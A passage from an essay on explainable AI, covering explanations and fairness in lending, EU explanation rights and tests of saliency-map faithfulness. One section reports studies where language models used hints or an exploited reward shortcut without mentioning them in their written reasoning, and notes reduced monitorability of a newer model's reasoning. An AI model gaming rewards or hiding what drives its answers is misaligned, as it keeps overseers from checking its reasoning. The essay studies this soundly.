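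| They let people report whether a model meets a formal definition of fairness | Low weight on a sensitive feature does not establish fairness between groups |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The search depends on a definition of fairness that authors often leave unstated |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Removing patterns specific to one group can make the model worse for that group |
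| They inform people's judgements of fairness | An auditor concerned with outcomes may not need them, and they may mislead |
| They make people see a system as fairer | When they reveal bias, people see it as less fair |
| They let people put their own idea of fairness into practice | People may reject correct advice or accept wrong advice as a result |

The claim about fairness in general is the weakest. Deck and colleagues quote Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who suggest that explainability can be considered "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness". The loan example is a counterexample, since the applicant's explanation was accurate but did not guarantee that the model treated the groups fairly.

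Deck and colleagues ask researchers to specify which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits. They don't conclude that explanations are useless. If an explanation shows a developer that postcode affects a model's decisions, it could prompt her to compare approval rates by group, but it cannot replace that comparison.

Judging a decision by its explanation assumes that the explanation is honest. Deck et al. and Schoeffer et al. both warn that developers can build explanations that look acceptable while the model uses a prohibited feature.

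### How people judge fairness

Early experiments mostly tested whether people found automated decisions fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, used invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion, or denied them the cheapest car insurance. They compared four styles of explanation: how much each input counted, what would have changed the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same demographic categories.

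In interviews, 19 participants raised concerns that could not be addressed with a list of input weights. Some objected in principle to judging a person by statistics about other people. Others cared whether the applicant could have done anything differently. One accepted a loan refusal as fair because, according to the explanation, an extra £2,000 of income would have led to approval.

Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation or none, and differences between the cases obscured any effect of the explanations. Style mattered mainly in the other experiment, where 65 people compared all four styles for the same applicant. Real applicants usually get only one explanation, so the first result is probably the better guide to practice.

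*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used a real model and real data to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. One version of the model gave weight to race, and another used data that the researchers had processed to reduce this bias. The researchers asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of six predictions each, with one of the same four styles of explanation.

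Participants rated the processed version as fairer and gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. Explanations of the individual case exposed this problem better than explanations of the whole model. In the most explicit style, participants read, for instance, that a defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been "Caucasian". This style clearly lowered ratings only among people who already considered it unfair to use race. About a third of participants considered it fair or were neutral, which supports the objection that users have different moral codes.

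The result about the most explicit style needs some caution, because it became statistically significant only after Dodge and colleagues added participants' prior views to the analysis. Such an explanation would also rarely reveal the bias. Changing the defendant's race reversed the biased model's prediction in only 23 cases and left it unchanged in 992. Although the model gave weight to race throughout, someone who saw one randomly chosen explanation of this kind would have had about a 2% chance of reading that race had made the difference.

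### Whether explanations help people correct discriminatory advice

Judging a system unfair helps an applicant only if it leads to better decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether it does. Their 600 participants read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI advised them and was wrong about six of the biographies, mistaking three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

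One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third group saw the advice with highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two models. Because both models gave the same advice on all 14 biographies, any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
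|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, so neither kind of explanation detectably helped people make better decisions. People rejected more advice when the explanation used gendered words than when it used job-related words. Gallaga's summary for the University of Texas, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points. But participants rejected both right and wrong advice more often, and did not get better at telling the two apart.

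Even so, highlighting gendered words made the error rates for women and men more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 41.3% of the time and men professors 21.9% of the time, a gap of about 19 percentage points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. With job-related words highlighted, the gap grew. Someone who cares only about equal error rates could call the gendered highlights a success, but a man whom participants now mistook for a teacher might consider them unfair.

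Participants who thought the AI was fairest rejected 31% of its advice, and those who thought it least fair rejected 52%. Their moral judgement affected what they did, but it was a judgement about the process and gave them no information about which biographies the AI had got wrong.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment closer to the loan example. The researchers asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with advice from a model deliberately biased against women. For some participants, the model used gender directly. For others, it used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Each participant first saw five men and five women, and the model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67.

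Participants were more likely to recognise the model as unfair when the explanation showed that gender counted against women, but not when it showed that a university counted against an applicant. This is the postcode problem, and it arose even though the explanation was simple, accurate and on the screen.

In both cases, explanations led participants to approve fewer women, which made their decisions less equal. Measured accuracy rose, but the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid late more often, to imitate historically biased data. Following the bias therefore improved the score.

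These results seem to conflict with those of Schoeffer and colleagues, whose participants resisted the AI when they saw gendered words. Perhaps the difference comes from the form of the explanation. The word "husband" highlighted in a biography looks like an obviously bad reason to call someone a teacher, while a chart in which gender lowers the chance of repayment may look like information about borrowers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions. Neither experiment tested these possibilities directly.

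Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model had failed the 80% rule. Some also learned which universities were associated with women. Without explanations, participants in the university version who learned both facts were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. With explanations, such information improved both their awareness and their decisions. Participants probably needed the group statistics to know there was a problem, and the explanation to see which applicants it affected.

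Everyone had the same practice and received some information about bias between the two rounds, but the decisions of people without explanations did not become significantly more equal. Practice could still account for part of the change. A more serious doubt is that participants had just read what the rule required, so they may have approved more women to satisfy it without becoming better at recognising which women would repay.

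### What European law lets a person check

The refused applicant in the South could ask the bank for an explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" behind certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check.

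The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach a result from their data. The explanation must be intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

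Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made by people with the help of certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

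Under either law, the bank might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with a postcode in the North. That would give her grounds for a complaint, but neither right entitles her to the approval rates for Groups A and B, so she would not learn that their ratio is 0.70.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems.

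A loan officer may be able to override a network without knowing when she should. Every participant in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment could override it, but explanations did not help them choose the right cases. An officer who reads one application at a time also cannot see the ratio, so the bank would have to calculate it for her, and it may not have the data. The loan records that Goyal and colleagues started from did not include gender, because US lenders are not allowed to consider it, so the researchers had to invent it before they could measure any bias.

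## Why an explanation may not reveal the trait

The radiologist and the loan officer both look at an explanation on a screen and try to conclude something about the network behind it. Their reasoning needs four premises:

- The explanation reports what the network computes.
- The user understands the explanation.
- What she understands bears on the trait she wants to judge.
- She then judges or acts accordingly.

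Any step from producing an explanation to acting on it can fail, even if the others succeed. Suppose a network checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, and a heatmap is meant to show the radiologist which parts of the image it used. The heatmap might highlight the lungs although the network used a marker identifying the ward. If it does highlight the marker, the radiologist might mistake the bright spot for a software fault. She might see correctly that the network used the lungs for this patient and still not know how often it misses pneumonia. Or she might know that it often misses pneumonia and accept its answers anyway, because she has 80 X-rays to read.

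A large technical literature tests whether explanations are faithful, partly because researchers can do this without recruiting anyone.

### Deleting what the heatmap marks

DeYoung and colleagues' test removes the marked words once and records how far the network's probability falls. With images, researchers usually delete in steps. They remove the 5% of the image that the heatmap ranks highest, record the network's confidence, and repeat with the next 5% until nothing is left. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share removed. A faithful heatmap ranks the important parts first, so confidence should drop early and the area should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the parts back, so a large area is better.

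Removing part of an image means putting something in its place, and the replacement can itself affect the network's output. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, and the original network failed because the damaged images were unlike its training images. A large drop in a deletion test can have the same cause.

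Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters in medicine. Their network sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the deletion test with four kinds of replacement, one of which leaves the deleted patches out of the network's calculation altogether. Some of the scores, where lower is better:

| Heatmap | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Patches left out |
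|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, a random heatmap does about as well as the best method and slightly better than HiResCAM. With the patches left out, it does far worse than all of them. The order of the two leading methods also changes with the replacement, though their confidence intervals overlap. Poolpol and colleagues consider leaving the patches out the most principled choice, but not every kind of network allows it. (Theirs was right on only 57% of the test scans. They argue that a heatmap should describe a network faithfully however well it performs.)

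Incorrect explanations can also get high deletion and insertion scores. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect heatmap, can outperform leading methods on existing metrics.

### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with the unfamiliar images. It has four steps:

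1. Produce a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each version, train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

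If a heatmap has found the informative pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing pixels at random. On three collections of photographs, three common methods did worse than random at every level of removal: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative values while working back through the layers). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy heatmaps, did far better than random.

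This doesn't quite show that the three common methods are unfaithful. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps explain, and an image may contain the same information in more than one place. Suppose the pneumonia network relies entirely on the ward's marker, and its heatmap highlights exactly that. ROAR erases the marker from every X-ray and trains a new network, which learns to use the lungs instead. Accuracy barely falls, so the heatmap gets a poor score even though it is perfectly faithful.

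ROAR also gives some shapes better scores than others. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports an experiment that removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither choice contains any information about a network, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation.

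They then blurred heatmaps from several methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems, it improved the score in 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small, but their consistent direction is hard to dismiss. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did well in the original experiment, may also have done so partly because of the shape of what they mark. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

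### Randomising weights and labels

Another kind of test changes the network but not the image. If a heatmap stays the same when the network changes completely, it cannot be explaining the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) changes the network in two ways.

The weight test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM did not, even after the network had lost everything it had learned.

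In the label test, a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, so it learned nothing that applies to new images. Guided Backprop's heatmaps did change this time, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily accept as sensible.

Adebayo and colleagues compare these heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a network. The output looks very similar to some heatmaps. If the pneumonia network's heatmaps came from a method that behaved like an edge detector, they would trace the ribs and lung borders whichever network the hospital installed, and a radiologist might well find them convincing.

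Later work found problems with this test too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a single digit on an empty background contains little else to highlight, so any method may give similar heatmaps for a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network and gave a clearly different heatmap for a random one, so it passed. They don't dispute that a heatmap should depend on the network, but they conclude that the test may be too easy to pass to show which method is better.

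In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that pure noise scores very well on these checks, because two random heatmaps have nothing in common. They also show that randomising the later layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to some part of an image, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should leave that part blank before and after randomisation. Some networks have connections that carry values past a layer unchanged, so randomising one layer changes the outputs surprisingly little. A faithful heatmap may therefore score worse than a noisy one.

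The tests give conflicting results for Guided Backprop. It failed the original weight test but passed on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. It did worse than random under ROAR but clearly beat plain gradients in Binder and colleagues' experiments, which covered regions with a blurred copy of the image. To find out whether the pneumonia network uses the marker, a developer would do better to erase the marker and see whether the answers change than to pick the method with the best general score.

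### When explanation methods disagree

Most developers don't run any of these tests on their own networks. They apply a couple of explanation methods and look at the results, which often conflict. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered it in their daily work.

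Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the network gives a score of 1 if it detects a cloudy patch in either lung and 0 otherwise, and a patient has a patch in both. One method covers each lung in turn. The score stays at 1 because the other patch is still visible, so both lungs get an importance of 0. Another method averages over the orders in which the patches could be added to a clear X-ray. Whichever patch is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, so each lung gets 0.5. Both results are correct because the first method measures the effect of removing one patch, while the second divides the credit for the score between the two.

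A radiologist who sees two such heatmaps cannot know this. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. That would spare users some confusion, but it could also remove a useful warning, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that current explanation methods don't address well-defined problems, so nobody can say what a correct answer would be. Their main evidence is that popular methods systematically assign importance to features that are independent of what the network predicts.

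This can happen even with a good network. Suppose the brightness of a lung patch is the effect of disease plus the effect of exposure, which varies between X-rays for reasons unrelated to illness. The brightness of an empty corner reflects exposure alone. The best way to estimate disease is then to subtract the corner from the patch:

(disease + exposure) − exposure = disease

A faithful heatmap marks the corner because the network uses it to correct for exposure. The corner alone doesn't indicate who has pneumonia, so the radiologist would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network relied on a spurious cue.

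Hooker and colleagues' artificial data have a similar problem. They created 16 features with a shared source of noise, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the other 12 first, and when the model's accuracy fell quickly, they treated this as a fault of ordinary deletion. But a linear model can use those 12 features to subtract the shared noise, so deleting them may have removed something the model used. The 12 features may therefore be important to the model even though they carry no information about the label.

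Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem formally, design a method for it, and then test the method against that definition. The definition of correctness would depend on the use. This approach seems right for questions like "does the network use the marker?" It is harder to apply to "is the network safe?", since people often turn to explanations because they cannot write down everything that safety requires.

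### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is still an output of the network, and it may leave out parts of the calculation behind the answer. It looks more promising than a heatmap, though, since the model produces it on the way to its answer, not afterwards.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One kind of hint was a remark that the user thought a certain option was correct. If the model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably made the difference. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

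When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Similarly, a hospital's model might change its diagnosis after reading a doctor's guess in the notes, then cite only the patient's blood tests in its explanation.

In a further experiment, a model was trained on tasks where an unintended shortcut earned reward. The model learned to use the shortcut in nearly every case, but in most settings it rarely mentioned the shortcut in its reasoning. Training a model by rewarding its answers doesn't necessarily make it more honest about its reasoning.

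The hints were simple, however, so a model could use one without working anything out in writing. On a task with many steps, the model may have to write more of them out. Written reasoning can also be strong evidence when it reveals something. If a model writes that it chose an answer because of the user's remark, a reader has good reason to investigate, although she learns very little if the model doesn't mention the remark.

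The models in that study date from early 2025, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, meaning that it was harder to tell from the written reasoning what the model was doing.

### Whether the user understands the explanation

A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who doesn't know how to read it. Ras and colleagues warn that people may interpret the same heatmap differently, especially when they don't know which method produced it.

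The colouring of an explanation often misleads readers. Some methods calculate whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, but software often displays only how much it counted. A bright patch on the lung might then mark pixels that the network counted against pneumonia. Adebayo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients after randomising several groups of a network's layers. The outline of a bird remained visible when the display left out the pluses and minuses, although these were no longer related to the original ones.

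The user also needs to know which answer the heatmap explains. Poolpol and colleagues distinguish heatmaps for a particular diagnosis from heatmaps of whatever the network attended to, regardless of diagnosis. If a heatmap of the second kind highlights a lesion, it shows only that the network used that region, possibly as evidence that the lesion was benign.

A hospital can deal with many of these misunderstandings through training and clear labels. Others are harder to fix, as Jabbour and colleagues found when they showed clinicians heatmaps from a biased model.

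### From one explanation to a trait

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Deep Learning* that a method is faithful as long as it is right about the information it gives, so a method that reveals very little can easily be faithful. For example, "the network used something in the left lung" may be true, but it would be true of thousands of networks, both good and bad.

How much an explanation reveals about a trait also depends on the trait. Explanations reveal the most about confidence, because a radiologist compares the network's reasons with her own one patient at a time, and she learns something from each comparison if the explanation is faithful. They reveal much less about safety, which concerns every patient the network will assess.

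Suppose one X-ray in 100 has the ward's marker, and the network goes wrong only on those. The radiologist looks at heatmaps for 50 randomly chosen X-rays. The chance that none of them has the marker is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. She would need 299 X-rays for a 95% chance that at least one has the marker, and she would still have to notice it and recognise it as a problem. If she already suspects a particular cue, collecting X-rays that have it is far quicker.

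Heatmaps are also weakest for the most dangerous mistakes, such as a missed case of pneumonia. The network may output "no pneumonia" because it detected no sign of it anywhere in the lungs, in which case no particular region explains the output. In Poolpol and colleagues' breast scans, most methods highlighted the lesion when there was one, but their heatmaps differed much more on a scan without a lesion.

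Collecting many explanations helps because, as Ras and colleagues observe, people can analyse individual predictions together to find patterns in a model's behaviour. If a developer finds that 150 of 2,000 heatmaps highlight the same corner, she has a good reason to look there. But she needs the patients' outcomes to know how many of those 150 got a wrong diagnosis and what harm followed. To assess fairness, she needs results by group, as in the loan example.

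The table below lists what four kinds of explanation could show about each trait if they were completely faithful and the user read them correctly. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer.

| | Confidence | Trust | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap** | The network used the region that the user would have examined | Its errors share a visible pattern, if she sees enough of them | It used a visible spurious cue in this image | It used a feature that her code forbids, but not what that feature stands in for |
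| **Counterfactual** | The change that would alter its answer would alter hers too | A small change would have been enough to reverse this answer | A medically irrelevant change, such as erasing the marker, reverses the answer | Changing only a person's gender would have reversed the decision |
| **Prototypes** | It compared the case with ones that she would have chosen | The nearest known cases had the same diagnosis | Nothing in the training data is close to this case | People it treats as similar got the same decision |
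| **Written reasons** | The stated argument resembles her own | The argument cites facts that she can check | It states a dangerous assumption or plan | It states a principle that she can accept or reject |

Most of these entries are about one case, so an explanation that reveals a problem doesn't show how common the problem is. An explanation that reveals no problem is even weaker evidence. A counterfactual that reverses a woman's loan refusal by changing only her gender proves that gender mattered in her case. But if the change makes no difference, the network may still discriminate against other women, or against her through her postcode.

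Of the four traits, trust is the one that explanations reveal least. To decide whether a network's answers still need checking, users need a record of how often it is right and on which cases. An explanation can at most help them sort that record into groups.

### Judging accordingly, and conflicts between traits

A user may understand a faithful and relevant explanation and still make no better use of it. This happened among the participants in Schoeffer and colleagues' study who saw gendered reasons, and in many of the experiments on overreliance.

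Sometimes the user cannot respond well because the traits conflict. The best-supported conflict is between confidence and catching mistakes, which matters for both trust and safety. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, participants caught fewer errors with the explanations they trusted more.

Something similar happens when developers choose a method. Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer methods that average several noisy heatmaps because the result looks cleaner. The original SmoothGrad is one of these methods, and it did no better than a random guess under ROAR. The blurring experiments showed that ROAR has faults too, but these mostly favour smooth heatmaps, so they don't obviously explain SmoothGrad's poor result.

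Confidence can also conflict with safety because of how the network itself works. Suppose network A uses only the signs that radiologists look for, and misses 12 of every 100 cases of pneumonia. Network B also uses faint textures that no radiologist can name, and misses 6. By the definition of confidence, users should prefer A, but B protects more patients, provided the textures remain a reliable sign at the next hospital.

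Ethics conflicts with trust when a forbidden feature is informative. If the bank removes postcodes to comply with its code of ethics, its network may make more mistakes about who will repay, so officers would have to check more of its decisions. A better explanation shows this conflict, but the bank still has to decide how many extra mistakes it will accept.

### Replacing the explanation or the network

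Several researchers have concluded that better heatmaps will not be enough. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* makes the best-known proposal, which is to use models that people can read, so that they don't need a separate explanation that might be wrong. Li and colleagues agree that an explanation is certainly faithful when the model really bases its decision on it. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She argues that a simple model often does as well on tables of meaningful quantities, such as income and debts. A bank with a dozen figures per applicant should at least try a simple model before buying a neural network.

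Interpreting a model is harder with X-rays because a pixel means nothing on its own. A prototype network shows the radiologist which typical cases it used, but it calculates similarity from inner-layer values that she cannot read. A readable model solves the problem of faithfulness, but it does not make the user's judgement easier or guarantee that people will use the model well. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on house prices, people who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a serious mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded the participants.

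Tim Miller starts from that judgement in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), where he proposes that systems stop giving recommendations and explaining them. The radiologist would instead name the diagnoses she is considering, and the system would give the evidence for and against each. She would have no answer to accept without thinking, and the evidence would fit the way she already works. The idea is attractive for difficult cases, but the main objection is that the evidence still comes from a network, so someone has to establish that it is sound. The approach also takes time, and a doctor who asks only about the diagnosis she favours may find plenty of support for it. Bansal and colleagues' system did something partly similar on doubtful questions and did not significantly improve accuracy, although their participants still saw a recommendation.

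Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König make a more modest proposal in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023). They want researchers to say what an explanation is for before they choose or design a method. This would prevent a lot of pointless disagreement. In the example with two cloudy lungs, a doctor who asks "would the answer change if the left lung were clear?" needs the method that gives 0, while the method that gives 0.5 is for a different question. But a clearly stated purpose can still be a bad one, such as "increase the user's trust", which a company could achieve with fluent explanations of a poor network. The proposal works best when the purpose is to answer a question whose answer can be checked.

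Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues make the most radical proposal in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). They argue that explanations added to an opaque network rest on a paradox. If an explanation matched the network completely, the network would no longer be opaque, so any explanation of an opaque network is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They propose that qualified experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the system on that basis. They still see a role for technical study of how models work and accept that explanation methods can help with debugging, but they object to using such methods to make users trust a system.

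The case for verification is strong for trust and safety, because a hospital can measure the network's error rate directly by comparing its answers with final diagnoses, without anyone understanding the network's weights. The paradox is less convincing, because an explanation can be true without being complete. Erasing the ward's marker from X-rays can show whether the network depends on it, even if nearly everything else about the network remains opaque.

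Verification is also limited, because experts can only test for the failures they think of. Examining how the network reached its answers is one of the few ways to discover that a test was missing. For ethics, results alone are not enough, because the loan officer would still have to find out why the network made its decisions, however many outcomes the bank verified.
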